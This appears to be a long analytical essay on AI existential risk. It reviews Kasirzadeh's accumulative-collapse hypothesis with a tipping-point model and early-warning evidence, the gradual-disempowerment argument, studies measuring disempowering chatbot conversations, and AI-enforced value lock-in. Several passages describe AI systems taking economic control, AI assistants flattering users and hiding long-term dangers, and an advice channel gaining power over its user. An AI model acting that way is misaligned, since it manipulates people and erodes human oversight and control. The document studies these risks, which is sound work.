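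Kasirzadeh argues mainly against Ord, who wrote in 2020 that he used "catastrophe" in the usual sense of "a single decisive event", as opposed to a combination of events that are bad in total. She acknowledges that he elsewhere contrasts nuclear war with climate change, which results from the small effects of everyone's choices. Even if Ord was only defining a word, a definition influences what people look for. Analysts who look for the decisive moment in an accumulative collapse will find the trigger and may miss the years of damage that made it fatal.

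Greaves's expected-value definition has a similar gap, because it also applies only to single events. If twenty disruptions each remove 5% of the remaining expected value, together they remove about 64% of the original, but none comes close to her 50% threshold.

Ranking harms by recoverability can go wrong when each harm is judged separately. Researchers usually separate "social" risks of AI, such as discrimination and misinformation, from existential ones, partly because they think society can recover from the social ones. In a 2023 interview, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his own concerns from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". But if Kasirzadeh is right, some social harms are early stages of an existential catastrophe. Anyone who judges each harm separately will then conclude every time that society can recover,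 even while its ability to recover is disappearing.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". Each letter of MISTER stands for a kind of harm. She uses the scenario to show how the causes could connect, but it provides no evidence that they will.

| Letters | Harm | The world in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| M | Manipulation by AI assistants and agents | Personalised propaganda and deepfakes make rational public debate nearly impossible |
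| I | Insecurity threats | Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories design deadlier pathogens, and people struggle to tell real documents from fakes |
| S and T | Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies as well as autocracies watch their citizens |
| E | Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth |
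| R | Rights infringement | Privacy breaches and discriminatory profiling are routine, and people censor themselves |

These harms make each other worse, partly by weakening the remedies. Political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes make it hard for governments to respond to mass unemployment with a universal basic income. Voters are less likely to demand those taxes because manipulation has ruined public debate and people who fear surveillance keep quiet. Countries struggle to cooperate against cyberattacks because the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, which wage economic war on each other with automated sanctions.

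Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and financial markets that AI had already destabilised collapse. People protest and riot, and order is hard to restore because years of disinformation have left them unwilling to trust each other or the authorities. AI systems in healthcare and communications also begin to fail, because errors that mattered little in normal conditions become serious in a crisis. Each government is too busy with its own emergency to join a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

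In Kasirzadeh's scenario, recovery becomes "extremely challenging" because the crisis has disabled the institutions that would organise it, and irreversible collapse is a real possibility. This conclusion is more cautious than her hypothesis, which requires an unrecoverable collapse.

The trigger also weakens the example. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but an attack on the power grids of three continents is a large shock that might cause a catastrophe even in a healthy society. To show that accumulation matters, the scenario would need a shock that society could have survived in 2025 but not in 2040.

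### How slow stress causes a sudden fall

Kasirzadeh bases the hypothesis on systems analysis, the study of how disturbances spread through connected parts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a power cut that can bring down the internet, which can cause further power cuts. The paper adds that many AI products rely on the same few foundation models, general-purpose systems that developers adapt for different uses. A defect in one could therefore cause failures in many places at once.

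The best real example of accumulated fragility comes from finance. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes how banks' cash reserves shrank during decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures caused little alarm and didn't prompt stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough, a shock could spread through the whole system. Vredenburgh considers financial crises the standard case of this type of risk because no single bank has to be powerful enough to cause one.

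Kasirzadeh mentions the mathematics of such thresholds without applying it. The standard example is the equation

*dx/dt = h + x − x³*

Here *x* can stand for how well a society functions, with values near 1 for a working society and near −1 for a collapsed one. The condition *h* stands for outside circumstances, and lower values are worse. The left-hand side is the rate at which *x* changes. *Tipping elements* (Barfuss, 2025), a course chapter on environmental modelling, explains the other two terms as feedback. The term *x* is reinforcing, because it pushes a system above zero further up and a system below zero further down. A working government, for instance, collects the taxes that keep it working. The term −*x*³ is balancing, because it stops either movement from continuing forever.

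The system rests where the right-hand side equals zero, which is at 1, 0 and −1 when *h* is 0. The states at 1 and −1 are stable, so the system returns to them after a small disturbance. The state at 0 separates them, and a shock that pushes *x* below 0 sends society into the collapsed state.

As *h* falls, the good state and the dividing line move towards each other:

| Condition *h* | Good state | Dividing line | Smallest shock that causes collapse | Recovery time after a small shock |
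|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 5.3 |

Recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink by about 63%, in the model's time units. The two states meet when *h* is about −0.385 and *x* is about 0.577, where the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3*x*², is zero. If *h* is any lower, the good state no longer exists, and *x* falls to about −1.15 even without a shock.

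Suppose *h* worsens by 0.01 a year and society adjusts much faster than that. Over 38 years, *x* declines from 1 to 0.63, which people might regard as disappointing but tolerable. Soon afterwards it drops by about 1.7. This process would look sudden to someone who studied only the last year and gradual to someone who studied all four decades, so a rule that ranks harms by speed would give it two different priorities. A shock can also bring the collapse forward. In year 20 it takes a shock of 0.67 to cause a collapse, so society would survive a shock of 0.5, but it would not survive the same shock in year 30.

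Even if people undo all the damage and return *h* to 0, society stays at −1, because the collapsed state is also stable at *h* = 0. That state disappears only when *h* rises above about +0.385, so recovery requires considerably better conditions than those before the decline began. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. *Hysteresis and Stabillity* (Chow, Morris and Rabbah, 2020) uses the same equation to show that a system needs at least two stable states to have hysteresis. A pendulum with friction has only one, hanging straight down, so it has no hysteresis.

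Hysteresis makes recovery harder, but not necessarily impossible. In the model, people can recover by improving *h* enough or by pushing *x* back over the dividing line through a very large reconstruction effort. If conditions are still poor, that push must be larger than the original shock. At an *h* of −0.2, a shock of 0.67 causes the collapse, but reversing it takes a push of 1.3. The collapse is permanent only if the survivors can do neither, and the equation doesn't represent what they are able to do.

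The model shows that slow pressure can produce a sudden fall that is hard to reverse, even when the rules of the system stay the same. It does not show that societies work this way. Nobody has measured *h* for a society, and a single number for how well a society functions leaves out almost everything.

### Whether anyone would see it coming

The table also shows a possible warning sign, known as critical slowing down. As the system nears the threshold where the good state ends, its recovery time after small disturbances rises from 0.5 to 5.3 units of time. Disturbances begin to overlap, so measurements vary more and each one resembles the last more closely. With the same random noise throughout, the variance in this model increases about tenfold between the first and last rows, and the correlation between readings one unit of time apart rises from 0.14 to 0.83.

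These changes are appealing as warning signs because an observer could detect them without understanding their cause. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* reviews some successes in lakes. Carpenter and colleagues gradually changed the fish population of a Wisconsin lake to favour predators, and saw variance and correlation increase before the lake's ecosystem shifted. Sediment from another lake showed that it flickered between clear and cloudy water for years before it became permanently cloudy. But lakes are the ecosystems in which theory most strongly predicts such signs, and even there O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found them to be of limited use with real data, in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

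False alarms are a serious problem. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied honeybee colonies, which can collapse within a year or two of a mite infestation. Their simulations showed that the signs should exist. All their indicators became statistically significant over 10,000 simulated days, but beekeepers typically have records much shorter than those 27-plus years. In temperature data from real hives, they found trends that looked like critical slowing down, but the trends did little to separate the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature predicted collapse slightly better, but still only modestly.

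Warning signs can also appear too late or not at all. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, a 2026 study of systems with several interacting variables, found that the usual signs may emerge only very close to the threshold. When one system drives another, the first may show warning signs while the second shows none, according to *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025). Kasirzadeh's scenario has this structure, with a power failure spreading to markets and then to politics. A collapse caused by a sudden shock may also come without these signs. In the worked example, recovery times have only slightly more than doubled when *h* is −0.3, but a shock of 0.5 can cause a collapse at that point.

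Proverbio and colleagues could compare colonies that died with those that survived. But there is only one global civilisation, and it has not yet suffered the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, so nobody can check how often an indicator of that collapse would be wrong. Researchers could test indicators on smaller systems, such as regional power grids, but the results might not apply to the whole world.

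### Would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On this view, a social breakdown is terrible but not an existential catastrophe. Europe's recovery from the Black Death supports the objection.

She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, so a collapse in one region or sector can quickly become global. Her example is COVID-19, which began as a health crisis in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. She also cites the MISTER scenario, but she wrote it to include a global collapse, so it can't be evidence that one would happen.

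Kasirzadeh's reply is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread. Unlike most historical collapses, a global one would also leave no unaffected region to send help. But the objection was about recovery, and COVID-19 supports it, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. Connections that spread damage can also spread vaccines, spare parts and knowledge. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, Kasirzadeh has given a reason to raise the chance of a catastrophe, but she has said much less about the chance of no recovery after one.

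Ord's example of an unrecoverable collapse includes a ruined environment, which explains why the loss would be permanent. The MISTER scenario includes no comparable damage, unless the wars at the end cause it. Farmland, mines and libraries survive a blackout. Riots and distrust would make the first years awful, but they don't explain why people would still be unable to organise themselves three centuries later.

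The argument would be stronger if it identified something that survivors need and AI has removed, such as practical knowledge. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security warned that over-reliance on any one technique reduces resilience. The study adds that AI in agriculture may lead to the loss of local knowledge. If farmers forget how to manage without automated irrigation, they may struggle when it stops. Repairs might also depend on one another. If engineers needed AI systems to restart the grid, and those systems needed power from the grid, a blackout would be hard to end. These mechanisms could make a collapse deeper and longer. To make it permanent, they would have to prevent people from relearning the skills over many generations, which is hard to believe without further damage.

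Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore makes a strong case for worrying about a collapse that lasts for decades, and a weak one for worrying about a permanent collapse. (A permanent loss of human influence, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) considers, would not need a collapse at all.)

### Resistance, and the missing tests

The scenario also depends on people failing to stop the decline while they still can. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh includes feedback that reinforces risks but omits feedback that would restrain them. Disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded protective rules on AI. The people in Kasirzadeh's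 scenario riot after the blackout but do little in the earlier years, when they could have changed course.

If resistance is strong enough to reverse the sign of the reinforcing term, the equation becomes *dx/dt = h − x − x³*. It then has exactly one resting state for every value of *h*, and that state is stable. Worsening conditions still do harm, but society declines smoothly and recovers along the same path when conditions improve, so there is no hysteresis.

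Past resistance doesn't prove that future resistance would work, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also expects conflict over AI to cause serious disruptions of its own. A movement that sabotages infrastructure might cause the crisis it wanted to prevent. His objection therefore makes an unopposed slide into collapse less plausible, but it doesn't show that society would correct itself in time.

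Kasirzadeh recommends testing the hypothesis with computer simulations of how AI harms interact. Later work on similar ideas is qualitative. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a flowchart in which capable AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper on harms that build up through repeated use of AI, calls its own scenario illustrative. Neither paper measures whether disruptions in one part of society weaken another part enough to cause a collapse.

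A simulation would provide limited evidence because its outcome would depend heavily on its assumptions. The simulated society will probably collapse if programmers assume that every harm reinforces the others, and will probably survive if they assume strong resistance. It would be more useful to estimate those effects from data, for example by checking whether places that suffered one AI-related disruption took longer to recover from the next. Researchers also need to establish whether the relevant systems have thresholds of this kind. Proverbio and colleagues report that several famous "regime shifts" in ecology and climate science may not be critical transitions. In the bee models they analysed, the size of a healthy colony shrinks continuously to zero as more foragers die, whereas the worked example has a jump.

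### Monitoring a risk that builds up

Kasirzadeh then considers a second objection, that her model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. If nobody can track how thousands of small disruptions combine, regulators can't act on the hypothesis. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to how AI systems interact with the rest of the world, and so to what regulators should monitor. The paperclip example is simple and elegant, but it ignores those interactions.

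However, a realistic account of how society could collapse doesn't enable anyone to measure how close the collapse is. Kasirzadeh concedes that researchers still need methods for identifying thresholds, finding early warnings and estimating probabilities. Her two replies therefore leave the central claims open, because the first doesn't establish that a collapse would be permanent and the second doesn't establish that anyone could detect its approach. She says there is no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, which may be true but doesn't show how probable either hypothesis is.

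She proposes two tiers of governance. For decisive risks, she wants central oversight of advanced AI development, with international monitoring and emergency plans similar to those for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Separate bodies for ethical risks and catastrophic risks might miss harms that build up between their areas of responsibility. She also wants safety researchers to give equal attention to how social harms compound.

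Such a network would be useful even if it could never predict a collapse, because it could show which services depend on the same AI system. But regulators who wait for clear evidence may wait too long. Kolt and colleagues point out that the case for strong intervention in a complex system can weaken over time, even as the evidence improves, because the intervention stops working. For example, closing a border does more good before an epidemic has spread than after. This limits how far option value can justify waiting.

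Vredenburgh thinks a serious accident is less likely to prompt governments to act when risks are accumulative, because a system can absorb shocks quite well until shortly before it fails. The precautionary principle, roughly the rule against policies with a real chance of very serious harm, may not help. Suppose that *h* starts at 0 and each new AI deployment lowers it by 0.002. The good state disappears with the 193rd deployment, even though that deployment lowers *h* by the same amount as the first. A regulator who assesses deployments one by one could reasonably approve them all, since each has clear benefits and adds hardly any risk. Caution makes sense only for the whole series, and the principle doesn't specify whether regulators should assess the series or each deployment separately.

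Vredenburgh recommends stress tests like those that central banks have used since the financial crisis to check whether banks would have enough capital and cash to survive a hypothetical shock. In the worked example, the test would estimate the smallest shock that causes a collapse, without waiting for the slower recoveries that might give a warning. A similar test could check whether a hospital can treat patients for a week without its AI systems, or whether engineers can restart a grid by hand. If they can't, the authorities can pay for training and backup equipment. That would also limit the damage from a single sudden attack, so governments can begin before deciding which of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses is right.

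## Gradual loss of human influence over economy, culture and state

The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would be obvious when it came, but people could also lose control of their future while the power stays on, the shops stay full and elections take place on schedule. In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term "gradual disempowerment" for people losing their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. They first made the case in *Gradual Disempowerment*, released in January 2025, and presented the shorter *Position* at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

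"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible" and therefore an existential catastrophe. If people could regain their influence after a bad decade, gradual disempowerment would be a serious political problem, but longtermists would have no special reason to rank it near extinction. The case for giving it priority therefore depends on why people could not regain that influence.

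### Six claims and two kinds of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through votes and purchases, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of control weaken.
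4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Explicit control is what people do deliberately to steer an institution, such as voting a government out or buying from a competitor. Implicit control comes from the institution's need for people. A government that mistreats its citizens risks strikes, emigration, falling tax revenue and soldiers who refuse orders, so it has reasons to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content even between elections. Because this kind of control isn't written into law, it can end without any law being repealed. It would also be harder to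 restore than the right to vote, because institutions would have to start needing people again, which means giving up machines that do the work better and more cheaply.

Oil states partly show what this loss could look like, because their governments get their revenue from oil and depend less on their citizens' labour. Another position paper, *Position* (2026), uses the comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose any incentive to do so. It overstates the point by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. But citizens of those two countries have little say in how they are governed, which is arguably a better illustration because it shows that people can be comfortable without having much influence.

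*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's income doubles from 100 to 200 while the whole economy, most of it now run by AI systems for their own purposes, grows from 100 to 2,000. People then control only a tenth of the economy, which is relative disempowerment, though many might welcome the change because they are richer. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer get what they need, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

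### Why nobody might be able to reverse it

Sienicki and Sienicki count surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have little influence and no realistic means of ever restoring it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people would have no way to reverse this loss of influence, because they would be losing the leverage they use to correct institutions. Workers can force a change by striking only if somebody needs their work. Consumers can force a change by boycotting a company only if they account for much of its revenue. Voters could still elect a reforming government, but it would have little to bargain with if AI companies paid most of its taxes and AI systems did most of its work.

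Pressure from one system can also defeat an attempt to restore human influence in another. Suppose voters elect a government that promises to limit how much of the economy AI systems may run. The companies affected can fund its opponents and threaten to move abroad. If AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, the public may come to see the limits as backward. A rival state that imposes no limits grows faster, which gives the government a reason to drop its own even if it still believes in them.

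A calculation with invented numbers shows how the point of no return could pass unnoticed. Suppose society's capacity to correct its course starts at 100 and falls by 5 a year, while the effort a correction would take starts at 20 and rises by 3 a year. After year 10, a correction would take more effort than society is capable of. If living standards rise until year 15 and then start to fall, the decline begins five years after the last chance to correct course.

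| Year | Capacity to correct | Effort needed | Living standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | Rising |
| 5 | 75 | 35 | Rising |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | Rising |
| 15 | 25 | 65 | Starting to fall |

After year 10, correcting the harm would take more capacity than society has left. People don't notice the harm until year 15, when correcting it would take 2.6 times their remaining capacity.

In this example, the harm appears too late to correct only because capacity falls while the effort needed rises. If capacity fell but the effort needed stayed at 20, the two would meet in year 16, and people would have a year to act after living standards began to fall. If the effort rose but capacity stayed at 100, they would have until almost year 27. So showing that people are getting weaker isn't enough to show that they will see the harm too late.

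The calculation also assumes that people gain no new capacity to correct the harm once they see it. Falling living standards might provoke a mass movement or an emergency government. If that raised capacity from 25 to above 65, correction would become possible again, and year 10 would not have been the point of no return. Anyone who argues that the loss is permanent therefore has to explain why a frightened and angry population could not regain enough capacity to reverse it.

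### What the argument assumes

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons for thinking that institutions serve people partly because they need them, but they mostly assume that AI will become able to replace people across the economy, culture and government. The oil states provide some support for the first claim. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios in general assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress could stall, or war or public backlash could interrupt it. By itself, an interruption would only delay the loss of influence. In the toy calculation, freezing both trends for five years moves the crossing from year 10 to year 15, and people gain more than those five years only if they use the pause to rebuild what they have lost.

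Connections between the economy, culture and the state could spread repairs as well as damage, so they don't by themselves show that a loss of human influence would be permanent. If a government gave every citizen shares in AI companies, it would restore some of their economic influence, and they could spend part of the income on defending the policy. For the loss to be permanent, damage has to spread from one system to another more easily than repair does. Kulveit and colleagues say only that distortions in different systems "may be mutually reinforcing".

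Kulveit and colleagues also don't claim to know where the point of no return lies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which discusses gradual disempowerment in armed forces, lists finding such tipping points among the research priorities they set out. It adds that the concept still needs a formal framework, even for military AI alone. The existence of a threshold is therefore a conjecture.

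Some critics question whether losing influence would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes after a couple of days with the paper, points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI systems really are aligned, meaning they pursue what people want, letting them make decisions could give people more of it, and refusing could be a grave mistake. This is a fair objection to treating every transfer of decisions as a loss. But a transfer that people can reverse also has option value, which may be worth some sacrifice to keep.

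### Whether owners would lose control too

The critic's main objection is that people will still own the companies, land and computers even if nobody earns a wage. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, since companies can quickly build more computers to run more AI workers. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earned beyond that cost at over 50% and give the proceeds to people.

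The critic accepts that most people could lose out badly this way. Governments that don't need their citizens' labour would have less reason to care about them, and power could end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But the critic sees little reason why those few would lose control too, provided that their AI systems are aligned. In the notes, the critic guesses that everyone losing control despite technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

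If the critic is right, the final state is less hopeless for humanity as a whole, because somebody could still reverse it. But on Pols and Romijn's view, it would still be irreversible for everyone else if the few dozen people who could restore their influence had no reason to. The objection changes the diagnosis more than it changes the case for concern, and it points towards remedies such as spreading ownership and limiting the power of executives. (Rulers might also entrench themselves deliberately, which would be a separate problem.)

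Kulveit and colleagues have also defended the stronger claim that even the powerful could lose control. In online discussion of the paper, a co-author argued that chief executives and prime ministers already serve the institutions they lead as much as they direct them. In return for money and status, they do what keeps the institution growing. On this view, even a chief executive who owns many shares may be unable to change what the company does. A co-author also expected legal limits on AI rights to be among the first safeguards to fail, which would undermine the assumption that all income ends up with people.

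The reply about leaders is plausible but incomplete. Shareholders today understand very little of what their companies do, yet they still receive the profits. Showing that they would lose the profits too requires a step-by-step account of how an owner's legal claim stops producing anything the owner wants, and critics have asked for one.

Past cases suggest that governments can reverse concentrated economic power. In 1911, the US Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil to split up. After the Second World War, Japan's government bought out rural landlords and sold most of the land to tenants. But both governments depended on their people's work and taxes, so these cases don't show what a government would do if it no longer needed them. Japan's reform also took place under American occupation, and a worldwide loss of human influence would leave no outside power to impose one.

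### Whether good advice would be enough

The critic argues that people with aligned AI systems could ask them where things were heading, and finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose power by accident when truthful assistants would warn them in time. A commenter in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that problems like gradual disempowerment would be solved if AI systems were corrigible, meaning that people could correct them, in a strong enough sense.

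Advice from AI assistants would help a great deal if people wanted it, believed it and could act on it, but any of these conditions could fail. People who would rather not hear that their way of life is unsustainable might choose an assistant that doesn't tell them. An assistant might also have to follow rules set by the institution at fault. In one co-author's example, a polite AI system tells its user that avoiding disempowerment would require massive government reform, then explains that it can't legally help with that and offers mental health advice instead.

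Relying on advice can also weaken the user's ability to judge it. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only talk gains power over events as its user stops questioning it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. A developer who checks before launch that no single answer could do much harm would miss this. An aligned adviser might do no damage with this power, but the user would be less and less able to tell whether the adviser was aligned.

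In the notes, the critic also tried to make the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, around 20 leading AI companies are spread over several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their systems for customers. Firms gain by selling assistants that flatter users and play down long-term dangers. People who benefit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, and some decide that an AI system's goal of making paperclips is as good a use of resources as any other. A few sensible people still use truthful assistants and keep some control, but they use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Nobody in this scenario needs to deceive the public about the danger, because most people would prefer not to know.

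### What cooperation would cost

The critic also doubts that such a small group of powerful people would fail to cooperate. Countries and companies might face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by giving its AI systems more autonomy, even though all lose if everyone does so. But if the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish the others for breaking an agreement, which can keep cooperation stable. AI could also help them negotiate and check compliance.

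A co-author agreed that this was a strong point, but said the outcome depends on how much people must give up to cooperate. If they must give up little, they may be fine, but if they must give up a lot, they could fall into the trap knowingly. Workers, companies, political parties and states also all compete at their own levels, so an agreement between two presidents might not restrain everyone else.

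A defender of the argument imagines two teams of people and AI systems competing for survival. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender expects the less careful team to win and its people to lose control. A sceptic replies that an aligned AI on the careful team could compete just as hard and let people decide at the end how to use what it had won. Keeping them alive in the meantime would cost little, since feeding everyone takes only around 1% of world output today.

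Much of this disagreement depends on whether human control has a one-time cost or a continuing one. Suppose two companies are otherwise equal, and one spends 10% of its resources once to make sure that its AI systems are aligned. If they grow at the same rate afterwards, it stays at 90% of its rival's size. Now suppose instead that supervising its AI systems makes it shrink by 2% a year relative to its rival. After 35 years it is about half its rival's size, and after a century about 13%. The argument that humans would lose influence permanently requires a continuing cost, or a contest so close that a single delay is fatal. Defenders of the argument expect checking AI systems to stay expensive even if aligning them becomes easy, while sceptics expect aligned systems to take over the checking. Nobody has good evidence about which will happen.

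Finally, the critic suggests leaving much of this work until later. A coup or an AI takeover may leave no time to respond, but people would understand a gradual process much better once it was under way, and they could use powerful AI to help. This option-value argument for waiting works only if the evidence arrives in time. In the toy calculation, waiting five years is safe if somebody is measuring society's capacity to correct its course, but waiting until living standards fall is not.

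### Attempts to measure the loss and model recovery

Researchers have begun to measure parts of the process. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) simulates 151 million American workers with more than 32,000 skills and calculates what share of those skills, by wage value, AI systems can perform. The index measures exposure, meaning where AI could replace people rather than where it has done so. It does not measure whether displaced workers could regain their position.

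In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic at the time, and Douglas and Duvenaud had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They counted a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it moved someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that conflicted with their values. A Claude model screened the conversations, and a stronger one rated those that remained. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

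Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. They found signs that this had actually happened in 0.048%, and signs of actions that conflicted with the user's values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell whether this was because of the AI models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings.

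Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This somewhat supports the worry that people will not choose the most honest adviser. But the study could only examine single conversations, so it can't show whether a person recovered their judgement a week later, still less whether a society could recover its influence over government. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem than the one they measured.

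Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, come closer to the question of recovery. They model human capability *H*, from 0 to 1, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, *D*:

*dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD*

The first term on the right-hand side represents learning. People learn at rate *α*, but only from work they still do themselves, and faster if they already know something. The constant *ε* = 0.01 lets them relearn a skill from nothing. The last term represents forgetting, at rate *β*. In a second equation, delegation grows whenever AI is more capable than people, and faster when others are delegating too.

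In the simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80. It falls to 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 when AI reaches 0.90. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI nearly doubles human capability at that last level, to about 0.31, but this is still less than a third of full capability.

Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from empirical studies. In one, 19 experienced endoscopists found 21% fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after 12 weeks of using it. But they warn that such evidence supports only the rates of decline, and that the sharp threshold follows from the form of their equations. The threshold is at least a testable prediction. GPT-4 had already reached it in March 2023 by their comparison of benchmark scores, although they treat those scores as an upper bound on what AI can do in real work.

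They also claim that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Their equation supports a weaker conclusion, that recovery would be slow but possible. If people stopped delegating completely, capability would climb from zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/*α* years, because each thing they relearned would make the next one easier. With a learning rate (*α*) of 0.1 a year, that is 46 years. If the rate of 0.013 that Park and colleagues estimate from school mathematics results is a yearly rate, it is about 350 years, which is hard to believe when children learn mathematics from scratch in about a decade.

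In the model, the loss is nearly permanent because people won't stop delegating to AI. As long as AI does the work better, they have no reason to practise, so they never begin the long recovery, even though they could. This suggests that a long AI outage, or a law against using AI for some tasks, could start the recovery, but would do serious harm in the meantime.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar route to permanent loss of human influence. The paper considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do at least nearly all human cognitive work. In this scenario, governments keep spending on visible crises at the expense of prevention, so experts leave, officials hand more decisions to AGI, and institutions lose the ability to question it. In the paper's simulations, human capacity falls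 below an irreversibility threshold after 15 to 20 years. Rules that let people contest decisions, together with guaranteed attention for important problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years.

These dates mark when the simulated institutions cross the threshold, but they don't establish that real institutions have one. Sahoo acknowledges that an institution could in theory rebuild its expertise after crossing it, but treats the loss as permanent because rebuilding would compete for money with crisis response and AGI, and rational institutions would refuse to pay. This conclusion depends on an assumption about what governments will pay for. Sahoo's remedy, constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, requires governments to invest before they lose the ability to do so.

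So far, the measurements show exposure and some change in individuals, while the permanence in the models follows from assumptions about incentives. Evidence of irreversibility would have to come from watching people try to recover. Researchers could follow the endoscopists after the AI is removed and see whether their skills return as quickly as they faded, or compare government offices that go back to making decisions without AI with offices that have always done so. Slow or incomplete recovery in many such cases would make a permanent loss more plausible, though it wouldn't prove that a whole society could not recover.

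*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that long-running studies and statistical forecasting might eventually detect disempowerment before the worst effects. The choice of indicators would matter as much as the quality of the forecasts. In the toy calculation, living standards give no warning until five years after the crossing. More useful indicators might be the share of government revenue that comes from people's work, how often officials overrule AI recommendations, and whether those decisions take effect.

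## A constitution enforced by AI

People could permanently lose their influence without anyone intending it. Rulers could also make an arrangement permanent on purpose by building an AI to maintain it. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that AGI would make this technically feasible for a wide range of values, over millions and perhaps trillions of years.

### Defining lock-in

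Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial chance afterwards. For example, if five forms of government each have a 20% chance of prevailing in the long run before a world war, and one of them has a 95% chance after it, the war has locked in the form of government, even if the victors take decades to introduce it.

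Global value lock-in applies the same idea to the values of the powerful. Powerful actors might end up with many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and any of them is very unlikely ever to adopt values outside that set. Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for lock-in that eventually ends, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is.

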